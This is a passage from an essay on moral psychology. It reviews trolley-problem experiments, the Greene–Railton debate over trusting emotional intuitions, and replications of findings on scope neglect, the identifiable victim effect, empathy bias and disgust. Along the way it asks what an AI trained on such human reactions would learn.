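In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and you can save them by flipping a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Roughly 70% of people would flip the switch and roughly 30% would push the stranger, according to *In Defense of Intuition*, Blumenthal-Barby's report on a 2016 lecture by Railton. Philosophers answer similarly. Sackris and Dale (2024) cite one survey in which 68.2% would divert the trolley and a later one in which 22% would push the stranger.

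Both cases trade one life for five, so something else must explain the difference. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues varied the footbridge case to find out what. When the agent pushed the man with his hands, 31% of participants approved, and when he used a pole, 33% did. When he dropped the man through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, approval rose to 59% if he stood beside the man and 63% if he stood far away. Touch and distance therefore made little difference, but participants approved much less often when the agent used personal force, meaning that his own muscles delivered the impact.

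Personal force is only part of the explanation. In another version, the agent must run along a narrow walkway to reach the switch that will save the five, knowing he will knock a man off on the way. Here 81% approved, although the agent hits the man with his own body. The man's death is a side effect of reaching the switch, whereas on the footbridge the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley.

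Many philosophers think it matters morally whether a victim's death is a means or a side effect, but hardly anyone thinks it matters whether the killer uses his muscles. If it doesn't, some of these verdicts are mistaken, but the experiment can't show which. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, points out that people may be too sensitive to the push or not sensitive enough to the death they cause with a switch, and Greene admits this. An AI that learned from these reactions would learn that killing with a switch is more acceptable than killing by hand, and it couldn't tell from the reactions alone which attitude to correct.

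### The dual-process theory

Greene explains the two verdicts with a dual-process theory, in which automatic emotional responses and slower conscious reasoning both influence moral judgement and sometimes compete. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings for common scenes and a manual mode that is more flexible but takes more effort. In the footbridge case, a strong emotional response usually overrides the thought that five lives outweigh one, while the switch case triggers no comparable response.

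Greene labels moral verdicts by how they are easiest to justify, whatever reasoning produced them. He calls the refusal to push characteristically deontological because it is easiest to justify in terms of rights and duties, and approval of the switch characteristically consequentialist because it is easiest to justify by comparing outcomes.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes how Greene's group tested the theory. The group scanned people's brains as they judged about twenty "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent directly harms someone, and about twenty impersonal ones. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in regions associated with reasoning. In a later experiment, doing a second mental task at the same time slowed people's consequentialist verdicts on hard personal dilemmas but not their deontological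 ones. Another team found that people who had just watched a comedy clip were more willing to approve of the push than people who had watched a dull documentary.

Berker doubts some of the evidence from the brain-scan studies. Activity in the posterior cingulate, a region linked to emotion, predicted consequentialist answers to the personal dilemmas, so emotion may contribute to those answers as well as to the opposing ones. The response times are also misleading. Answers approving of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average and answers rejecting it took 5.0, which Greene's group interpreted as the time needed to override an emotion. But their dilemmas included easy cases, such as an architect who considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building, and quick rejections of these can lower the average time for rejecting a harm.

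Suppose ten people all reject that idea in 3 seconds, and a harder dilemma takes each of them 7 seconds and splits them evenly. The average "yes" takes 7 seconds and the average "no" about 4.3, even though both answers to the harder dilemma took the same time. The original response times therefore don't support the theory, though the other experiments still give it some support.

### No cognitive miracles

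Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, draws moral conclusions from the theory. He argues that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. That trial and error may be our ancestors', as with the fear of snakes, our culture's, as when people who have never been hurt by a gun fear guns, or our own, as when we learn to avoid a hot stove by touching one. Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" (quoted in *Cognitive Miracles*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology), and it would be a miracle if our instincts about such a problem were reliably good.

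Under Greene's No Cognitive Miracles Principle, people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when they face unfamiliar moral problems. Greene thinks these problems include climate change, global terrorism and many questions in bioethics. He thinks the footbridge dilemma is also unfamiliar, because violence against an innocent person almost never does more good than harm. If deontological verdicts come mainly from automatic responses, the principle favours consequentialism on all these problems.

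Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. If two people know the same facts and still disagree about what to do, their intuitions probably conflict, and at least one of them is wrong. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) adds that conflicting intuitions must be wrong at least half the time. That follows only if the two sides are equally large, because if 90% of people share one intuition, perhaps only the other 10% are wrong. Dale also objects that people disagree about familiar problems.

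### Railton's case for trusting feelings

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, cites neuroscience research that describes affect as a flexible learning system, and he rejects the view that emotions are fixed reactions triggered by particular stimuli. On his account, the system builds an "evaluative landscape", a map of how good or bad various options are, and keeps updating it from experience.

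Railton's main example is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. The evidence is overwhelmingly on her side, but she senses that she is losing the jury. A growing unease leads her to drop her usual detached style and speak with feeling, and she wins. Her unease reflects years of experience with other people, more than she could have put into words. Greene accepts this psychological account and compares her to a chess expert, who sees at once that a move is good.

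Railton also describes a bus passenger who sees a terrorist with a bomb about to board. The passenger can save everyone on the bus by pushing an innocent person into the terrorist, so that both fall outside and die in the explosion. In Railton's informal surveys, most people approve. Like the footbridge case, this one involves pushing an innocent person to his death, so people's feelings must respond to more than the push. Greene grants that other features of the context may matter, though he suspects the bus case may trigger the same alarm as the footbridge case and merely make it easier to override. Informal surveys cannot settle who is right.

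The change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage is better evidence for Railton's view. He thinks many people changed their minds largely through empathy, after relatives, friends and colleagues came out as gay. If so, emotion corrected a prejudice it had helped to maintain. Greene finds this plausible but notes that families hostile to gay people routinely have gay children, whereas prejudiced white parents do not unexpectedly have a Black child. People's feelings improved because circumstances brought them into close contact with those they had rejected, and many prejudices are never corrected this way.

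### Learning with and without a model

Greene's main reply to Railton builds on work by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, who independently proposed in 2013 that the two processes in moral judgement correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner attaches a value directly to an action in a given kind of situation, based on how well that action turned out before. A model-based learner represents what each action leads to and works out the action's value from those consequences.

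Imagine a boy who has shoved people on three occasions, with results worth −12, −8 and −7. As a model-free learner, he gives shoving their average value, −9. After each new experience he adjusts the value a little:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here r is the latest result and α is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience can change the value. If a stranger steps in front of a van, shoving her would cause a bruise, worth −2, but spare her an injury, worth +22. A model-based learner adds these values, gets +20 and shoves her. The model-free learner still values shoving at −9, so it stands still.

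Even if the boy stumbled into her by accident and saved her, the value of shoving would rise only to −6.1 at a learning rate of 0.1. He would need four such rescues before it became positive, and he is unlikely to make them because the negative value keeps him from trying.

Real people do shove strangers out of the way of vans, partly because they can reason about consequences and partly because their feelings depend on context. Someone who has seen a few rescues may feel differently about a shove that looks like one. Railton's optimism depends on feelings being sensitive to many such differences. But a push off a footbridge looks like an assault, and Greene thinks we feel about it the way experience has taught us to feel about assaults.

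Greene illustrates model-free learning with experiments on rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing after it is full, leaving the pellets untouched. In another experiment, researchers gave rats food containing a substance that made them sick hours later. Rats with a long history of eating the food were slower to give it up than rats with little training. More experience can therefore make a response less flexible when circumstances change.

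Model-free learning takes little computation because the learner doesn't have to search through possible futures. A complicated model also gives the learner more chances to make mistakes. For these reasons, Greene thinks people should usually rely on their feelings. He concedes that some intuitions may use unconscious models, as when people apply the grammar of their language without thinking. But he doubts that this would help much in a new situation, because people can't directly inspect or revise an unconscious model. For example, someone who decides to push the man can't choose to stop feeling horrified by it.

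### Bad data and bad training

According to Greene, good intuitions require good data, meaning past cases that represent the new ones well enough. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. They also require a good trainer, meaning feedback that rewards what we ultimately value. If a rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste, every meal teaches it to eat more. A model-based rat, which chooses actions by predicting their results, would die too unless it somehow learned about the poison.

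The footbridge case is Greene's example of bad data. Pushing people off bridges nearly always ends badly, so our horror at it is a good guide in ordinary life, but in this story the push does more good than harm. Public controversies more often involve bad training. A man whose neighbours all doubt climate change may learn that he would lose friends by believing in it, which is unrelated to whether the climate is changing.

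Greene also changes the ending of Railton's trial. He imagines a prosecutor who reads the jury even better than the defence lawyer does, subtly arouses its racial fears and convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers are persuasive because they have learned from experience what other people feel, but only one uses the skill to do what is right. Greene concludes that intuitions work fairly well when a person's own interests conflict with those of her group, as when she is tempted to steal or break a promise. He trusts them much less when groups with different values and interests disagree.

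Careful thought won't necessarily remove the errors. Someone who weighs several feelings without knowing which to discount may reach a compromise between good and bad ones, or simply follow the strongest. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that philosophers still have to give reasons for thinking their moral intuitions trustworthy, even if a sophisticated learning system produces them.

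### When emotion is impaired

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, often disrupts people's emotions and decisions while leaving their general intelligence intact. Researchers have studied such patients with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card, but their penalties are so large that players lose money overall. The other two pay only $50 per card, but players make a profit overall.

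In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients showed no such warning response and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

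This seems to show people learning faster through feeling than through conscious thought, as Railton would expect. But Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks start with a run of wins. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients may therefore struggle mainly to give up a preference they have already learned. This still supports part of Railton's view, because it suggests that a healthy affective system does more than store old reactions.

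The patients also judge some moral dilemmas differently. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave Greene's dilemmas to six of them. Berker reports that the patients gave more consequentialist answers to the personal dilemmas than the comparison groups did. The difference appeared in the hard cases, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. Berker also notes that the researchers asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they think is permissible.

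In the gambling task the patients did worse by their own standards, since they wanted to win money. There is no agreed standard for judging their answers to the dilemmas. A consequentialist could say the damage removed a bias, while a deontologist could say it removed a proper sensitivity to killing. Patients with this damage also don't always calculate calmly. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that they rejected unfair offers of money more often than other people did, even though rejecting an offer left them with nothing.

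Psychopathy is another test, because psychopathic people respond weakly to others' distress. The evidence on their moral judgements is mixed. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They tended to treat both as serious, perhaps to make a good impression. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling offenders in advance how many of the acts were moral wrongs. Overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well offenders told moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

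Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas like the footbridge case much as other people did. Perhaps people need emotions to learn some moral distinctions, but those who lack the usual feelings can learn the accepted answers another way.

### Does the science favour consequentialism?

Berker argues that the best arguments for Greene's conclusion don't depend on the brain scans. Suppose someone says that we should ignore our horror at pushing a person off the footbridge because it responds to personal force, which is morally irrelevant. The claim that personal force is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and a brain scan can't confirm it. A survey is enough to show that people's verdicts depend on personal force.

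Guy Kahane questions the link between reasoning and consequentialism in *On the Wrong Track* (2012). In the footbridge case, most people find the consequentialist answer counterintuitive, but sometimes the counterintuitive answer is the one that goes against consequentialism. For example, most people find it obvious that you may lie to protect someone from serious harm, so a person who refuses out of a duty to be honest has to resist that intuition. The mental effort may therefore come from resisting an intuition, whichever theory the answer fits. If so, advice to reason more about unfamiliar problems doesn't automatically favour consequentialism.

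Greene replies that consequentialism results from applying model-based thinking to all of morality, because it values actions only for their consequences. But model-based thinking requires a goal, and Greene admits that his own view rests on basic value claims, such as that happiness is good. A model could also include broken promises and violated rights, and someone who cared about these for their own sake could reason just as flexibly about how to avoid them.

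Greene also accuses deontologists of inventing principles to fit their feelings. His example is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is harder to justify harming someone as a means than as a side effect. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, answers that philosophers have offered independent reasons for the doctrine. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that using someone's death as a means treats him as material for one's own plans rather than as an equal. We should judge the doctrine by whether any such reason succeeds, regardless of what brain science shows about the feelings that agree with it.

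Lott concedes that the findings on personal force matter, because they reveal an influence that people would reject. His argument also requires someone who can give and examine reasons. A system that learns only from reactions has no argument like Quinn's to examine, so it depends much more on evidence about where the reactions come from and when they go wrong.

Dale objects that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene gives learning to drive as an example, but a new driver can already judge distances and has ridden in cars since childhood. Climate change may be familiar to a climate scientist's daughter but much less so to her friend. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept of unfamiliar problems. He is right that there is no sharp boundary, but Greene could give a feeling gradually less weight as the amount of relevant experience decreases.

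A harder problem for Greene is that feelings and other fast responses don't always fail in new situations. *Cognitive Miracles* points out that people who have never seen a cartoon can probably still follow one, because the principles their minds use to track moving objects also work on drawings. To predict whether a moral feeling will transfer this well, we would need to know more about how it works. The notes recommend a rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth that doesn't require this knowledge. He advises trusting an intuition when a person's past experience is representative of the decision and has given her plenty of valid feedback.

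Hogarth's rule supports trusting a chess player's intuition, because she soon finds out when she has lost. It gives much less support to feelings about people who are far away or not yet born, since someone who harms them may never learn of it.

### Cases beyond anyone's experience

Railton and Greene disagree less about such cases than their examples suggest. Railton writes that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic", because people can learn through them only what their inborn sensitivities, past experience and concepts allow. If these are unrepresentative or biased, the resulting feelings will be too. Greene quotes this passage and describes the dispute as one of emphasis. Both accept that a feeling about an entirely new kind of case might be right, but neither thinks the feeling's strength, or the sophistication of the system that produced it, is enough to show that the feeling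 is right.

Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to delete one of a thousand identical copies of a digital mind. Nobody has lived through such a case and learned from the result. One person may be horrified because it seems like murder, and another may feel nothing because it seems like deleting a spare file. Asking a million more people would show how common each reaction is, but none of them would have the experience needed to tell which comparison is right.

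## How far do emotional reactions distort concern for others?

People rarely learn what happened to the distant strangers they helped or ignored, so experience does little to correct how they feel about such people. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to measure people's emotional reactions to dying birds, hungry children and rival baseball fans. Many of the famous results came from small studies, and some of the effects disappeared when other researchers repeated the studies with far more participants. A developer who trains an AI on human reactions needs to know which effects were replicated, because correcting for a bias that people don't have would add an error to the data.

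### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of shoppers at two malls in and around Atlanta. The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that new regulations would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. Households would bear the cost through higher prices, and the researchers asked shoppers for the most their household would agree to pay per year. About 400 people filled in each of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

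| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The number of birds rose a hundredfold but the average offer hardly changed, so the value per bird fell about ninetyfold. This is scope neglect, meaning concern that barely changes when the number affected changes greatly. Offers varied so much from person to person that the survey could have missed a real increase of about $35 between the smallest and largest versions. A proportional increase would have put the average for the largest version near $8,000, and the survey would have detected anything close to that. Households can't be expected to pay that much for birds, but half of them offered $25 or less, and most could have afforded more.

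Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people who read the question picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that the feeling this produces determines how much they offer to pay. The picture is the same whether the questionnaire mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000. If that is right, the offer reflects how sad an oiled bird is and is almost no guide to how much worse it is when more birds die.

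Suppose an AI in charge of a conservation budget took these averages at face value and added up the values of separate projects. A project that saved 200,000 birds would be worth $88 to each household, while two projects that saved 2,000 birds each would be worth $80 apiece, or $160 together. The AI would choose the two small projects over the large one and save 196,000 fewer birds. Anyone who wanted the large project approved could raise its value from $88 to $8,000 by splitting it into a hundred projects of 2,000 birds each.

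Economists have raised several objections to the survey. Exxon paid for it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the company expected the government to claim damages based on contingent valuation, which prices things that have no market by asking people what they would pay. Exxon therefore stood to gain if the method looked bad. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in a later foreword that the company did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies.

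A more serious objection is that each shopper saw only one number, whereas people in a shop can compare a small bag of rice with a large one. Boyle accepts this point and notes that surveys that offer several options tend to show more sensitivity to quantity. The questionnaire also gave the share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl that was dying, as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". A person who cared about the survival of the flocks could reasonably regard all three as small.

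The shoppers also may not have been stating what the programme was worth to them. In early trials many people tried to guess what it would cost instead, and the researchers rewrote the question to discourage this. They also discarded about 30% of the answers, including offers of $0 from people who thought the oil companies should pay. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US government recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a stated price. It also wanted any such survey to show that people's answers change with the scope of the programme. Some later surveys have passed that test, including one about enlarging a marine sanctuary in the Gulf of Mexico.

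The Atlanta results are a poor basis for putting a dollar value on ducks, and better surveys can reduce scope neglect. But most emotional reactions occur under conditions more like those in the mall. A person who winces at a news report has usually seen one number with nothing to compare it to, and so has a rater who scores a single answer about a famine. An AI trained on those reactions would learn the form of human concern that is least sensitive to how many are harmed.

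### One child or millions

In 1987 a toddler named Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and the public donated more than $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) opens with her case. It is a standard example of the identifiable victim effect, people's supposed tendency to do more for a particular person than for anonymous people in equal need.

Cases like Jessica's differ from statistics in many ways at once. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested four possible causes of the effect. A known victim is more vivid, her danger is certain, and it has already begun when people decide whether to help. She is also the whole group at risk, so rescuing her solves the entire problem. Only the last clearly influenced people in their studies. Small and Loewenstein then removed nearly all the information about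 the victim. In one experiment, they asked for donations to house a needy family, telling some people that the charity had already selected the family and others that it soon would. People gave more when the charity had already selected the family, even though nobody learned anything about it.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the most famous demonstration. Participants earned $5 for an unrelated survey and could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa gave $1.17.

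The researchers then tried to correct the inconsistency by telling people about it. Gifts to Rokia fell by about half, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, so people became more consistent by giving less. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. If these results are sound, they cast some doubt on the hope that a little reflection will improve raw sympathy.

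Claims that emotional reactions greatly distort concern for others may not be sound. In a meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley (2016) statistically combined 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the victim receiving help. Identification therefore accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping (0.05 squared). The effect appeared mainly for a single victim, and in studies with features such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for her situation.

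Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to accept a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. This publication bias makes effects look larger than they are. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for this bias, and the correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated parts of the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found that people responded no differently to Rokia than to the statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as a failure, with an effect size of 0.000.

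Participants in the replication said what they would give but didn't hand over any money, so it isn't an exact copy of the original study. A well-chosen photograph of a particular child may still increase donations, as charities believe. But the average effect across many situations is so close to zero that a developer shouldn't assume that naming a victim inflates people's concern for her.

Maier and his colleagues found that people didn't favour the single child, but also didn't give more when millions were in need. They suggest that the apparent special concern for individuals is instead ordinary scope neglect, a failure to respond to the number of people in need.

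### Does compassion fall as numbers rise?

Some psychologists go beyond scope neglect and claim that people care less in total as the number of victims grows. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which donations and warm feelings towards needy children began to fall as soon as there was a second child. Describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline. The researchers think the warm feeling that comes from helping is strongest for one person, and that people give less when they feel less of it.

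An AI that had learned scope neglect from people would be indifferent between saving one child and saving eight. An AI that had learned compassion fade would prefer to save the one, and it would sometimes make better decisions if it didn't know about the other seven.

The evidence for the stronger claim is mixed. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked just over a hundred Israeli students about sick children who needed an expensive drug. The students offered more for one child than for a group of eight, but only if they knew the children's names and faces. When another team repeated this with 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor their names and faces made a detectable difference to how much people offered or how much distress or sympathy they felt. The Americans could offer at most $5 of imaginary money, and many offered all of it, so the limit may have hidden some differences.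 But Butts and colleagues (2019) pooled the wider literature and found that people help larger groups slightly less.

In a related 1997 study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported that people preferred to save a given number of refugees from a small camp rather than a large one, apparently because the survivors were a larger share of the small camp. Three later replications all found the opposite preference. People do seem to respond to proportions, but nobody could have predicted the direction of their preference from the original study.

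Even the failed replications don't show that people's feelings reflect numbers well. The Americans felt about equally sad about one dying child and about eight, though eight is a much greater loss.

### Moving one child up the list

People may also be biased toward particular victims. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Daniel Batson and colleagues had students listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. A charity had put her on a waiting list for help that would make her remaining life more comfortable. The researchers told some students to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Every student could then move her to the front of the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the help more.

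Among the students who had tried to stay objective, 33% moved Sheri up the waiting list, compared with 73% of those who had imagined her feelings. Sheri was fictional, but the students believed that moving her up would make other children wait longer.

In a companion experiment, students whose empathy had led them to favour someone agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. This favouritism is easier to call an error than many biases, where people disagree about the right answer, because the students themselves thought it was wrong.

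There were only about 30 students in each group, so the true difference could be much smaller than 40 percentage points. It is also unclear whether one instruction raised empathy or the other lowered it. Researchers who pooled many such experiments found that telling people to stay objective lowers their empathy, while telling them to imagine the other person's feelings doesn't reliably raise it. The 73% may therefore be close to the rate among people given no instructions. That would make the finding more worrying, since raters who react to a sad story will seldom have been told to stay detached.

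A chatbot could easily make the same mistake. A user who describes her troubles is in Sheri's position, and the people who would lose out if she got what she wanted are not in the conversation. An AI that learned from the reactions of sympathetic listeners might help her jump a queue.

Mina Cikara has studied emotional reactions to members of rival groups. In a 2011 experiment by Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske, devoted fans of the Boston Red Sox and New York Yankees watched baseball plays while in a brain scanner. A region associated with reward responded when the rival team failed, even against a third team. Fans with a stronger response also said they would be more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a rival fan. The experiment had only 18 participants, which is very few for establishing a correlation with brain activity.

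Cikara, Emile Bruneau and colleagues (2014) assigned strangers to two invented, competing teams and told them about small misfortunes and strokes of luck that members of each team had experienced outside the competition. Participants felt less sympathy when something bad happened to a rival than to a teammate, and they took some pleasure in the rival's misfortune. When the researchers added people who belonged to neither team, they found that this gap came more from hostility to rivals than from unusual warmth towards teammates. Telling participants that the rivals had fallen behind didn't close the gap, but making the teams seem less like unified groups narrowed it.

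A similar pattern appears in real conflicts. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. In all three cases, people who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. Those who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the other group. Increasing people's empathy could therefore make matters worse if the increase is mainly for their own group.

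Partiality also appeared in the large study that failed to reproduce Kogut and Ritov's result. Its American participants offered less money to sick children described as Russian than to those described as American, and reported less distress and sympathy for them. The differences were small, about a fifth to a quarter of the typical spread between people's answers, but the sample was large enough to detect them. On the same scale, the study found no effect of the number of children or of naming them.

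Some partiality is defensible. Most people think a father may feed his own child before a stranger's, and some philosophers think he would be wrong not to. Taking pleasure in a stranger's bad luck because he is on the other team is much harder to defend.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom takes such findings as a reason to distrust empathy altogether when deciding what is right. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he defines empathy as feeling what one believes another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights whatever it is pointed at and leaves everything else dark. He objects to empathy in this sense, not to emotion in general. He wants people to replace it with compassion, by which he means caring about others without sharing their pain, and to use reason to decide what would help them most.

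One of his examples is a child who becomes terribly ill because of a faulty vaccine. Anyone who meets her and her parents will want to stop the vaccination programme. But suppose that stopping it would cause a dozen other children to die. Nobody can empathise with those children, because nobody knows who they will be, and if the programme continues, the children themselves will never know that it saved them.

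The example supports Bloom's argument without relying on the identifiable victim effect, which was part of his original evidence but has nearly vanished. Scope neglect still supports his claim that empathy is insensitive to numbers, and Batson's and Cikara's experiments support his claim that it favours some people over others. His case is still substantial, though he has less evidence for it than he did in 2016.

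The psychologists Jamil Zaki and Daryl Cameron reply that Bloom treats empathy too much like a reflex. They argue that people choose, often without noticing, when to empathise and with whom. If so, empathy is narrow partly because of people's motives, and people can widen it by changing those motives.

Cameron's best evidence is an experiment with Keith Payne (2011). They showed people either one child or eight from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. People who expected a request for money felt less compassion for the eight than for the one. Those who didn't expect a request showed no such drop. Cameron and Payne concluded that people hold back their feelings when they expect caring to cost them money. But this explanation assumes that compassion fade is a real effect, and the evidence for that is mixed.

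In later experiments, Cameron and colleagues (2019) repeatedly let people choose between describing a stranger in a photograph and trying to feel what the stranger felt. People chose empathy only about a third of the time and said it was hard work. They chose it more often when the researchers led them to think they were good at it. Schumann, Zaki and Dweck (2014) found that people who believe empathy can grow put more effort into it when it is difficult, for instance by listening longer to someone of another race.

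These results show that people can withhold empathy and that encouragement can make them try harder to feel it. It is less clear that trying harder makes them feel more, because instructions to imagine another person's feelings don't reliably increase empathy. Zaki could answer that most of those experiments used a sympathetic stranger, for whom people already felt a lot of empathy. A better test would use a rival or a foreigner, for whom empathy has more room to increase.

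Even if Zaki and Cameron are right that people can direct their empathy toward anyone, a person still has to decide who should receive it. If she feels nothing yet for the children further down Batson's waiting list, she can't learn from empathy that she has neglected them. She needs a principle of fairness or a count of the people affected, which Bloom would also recommend. The two sides disagree mostly about motivation. Zaki and Cameron think people would do more good if they widened their empathy, whereas Bloom thinks a less emotional kind of concern is more dependable.

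Their reply makes human reactions harder for a developer to interpret. If people choose whom to feel for, a lack of sympathy in the data might mean either that nobody is suffering or that the raters would rather not think about the suffering, and a developer couldn't tell which from video of the raters' faces.

### A bad smell and a bitter drink

The biases described so far involve feelings about the people concerned. It would be worse if unrelated feelings could change moral judgements, because a rater's verdict might then depend on how clean the office was. For several years, psychologists thought that disgust had this effect.

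In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues exposed people to something disgusting, then asked them to judge unrelated acts. The source of disgust was a foul-smelling spray in one experiment and a filthy desk in another. Those who felt disgusted judged more harshly, although in most of the experiments this was true only of people who pay close attention to their own bodies. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported that a bitter drink had a similar effect.

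Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment*, combined 50 experiments on whether disgust unrelated to an act makes people judge it more harshly. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, about a ninth of the typical spread between people's answers. After they corrected for publication bias, the figure was −0.01. They add that many of the experiments had flaws that would exaggerate the effect, so 0.11 is best read as an upper limit.

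Schnall and her colleagues replied that an average hides the effect of disgust on some people, such as those who are most aware of their bodies. Johnson and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in much larger samples and didn't find it. Landy and Goodwin had also found the largest effects for tastes and smells, so the bitter drink may still have an effect.

*Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports that eleven teams then repeated the drink experiment with 1,137 people, compared with 57 in the original. Participants drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and judged six stories. None of the combined results differed reliably from zero, and some were opposite to the predicted direction. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* records the replication as failed. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior* (2020) tested whether disgust makes people behave less ethically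 and found no effect in any of three replications, with 1,239 participants in total.

The estimated effect of incidental disgust on moral judgement has shrunk almost to zero, and a developer can ignore it. This supports the use of human reactions, because it suggests that not every passing feeling can sway moral judgements.

People who are more easily disgusted still tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. This correlation is much larger than any effect in the experiments, but it comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that disgust makes anyone harsher. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* presents evidence that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts harsh moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people give more extreme evaluations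 of things that have nothing to do with morality. Perhaps some people react strongly to everything. If so, an AI that averaged raters' scores would give these people extra influence, since their scores lie further from the middle.

### Which biases to expect

Scope neglect and group partiality are the best supported of these biases. Scope neglect is strongest when people see one number at a time, and its size depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question. Partiality appears in invented teams, in real conflicts and in a large study designed mainly for another purpose. Batson's result fits this pattern, though a single experiment with 60 students isn't enough to establish how much empathy for one person reduces fairness to others.

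The evidence for compassion fade is weaker. The identifiable victim effect is at most tiny on average, and incidental disgust has not been shown to affect moral judgement.

As with Szigeti's mental shortcuts, collecting more reactions would not average out scope neglect or partiality. If all the raters come from one country, they will on average favour that country's children over everyone else's. Training can amplify such an error as well as copy it, as omission bias in some language models shows.

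## Do a person's feelings agree with one another, and with other people's?

Even a developer who recruited raters from every country would have to decide which of each rater's reactions to record. A man halfway through a bag of crisps may reach for another one without enjoying it. The next day he may remember the crisps as a treat but say in the shop, if asked, that he would rather not buy any more. An AI that did his shopping would buy crisps or not depending on which of these reactions it had learned from.

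### Wanting without liking

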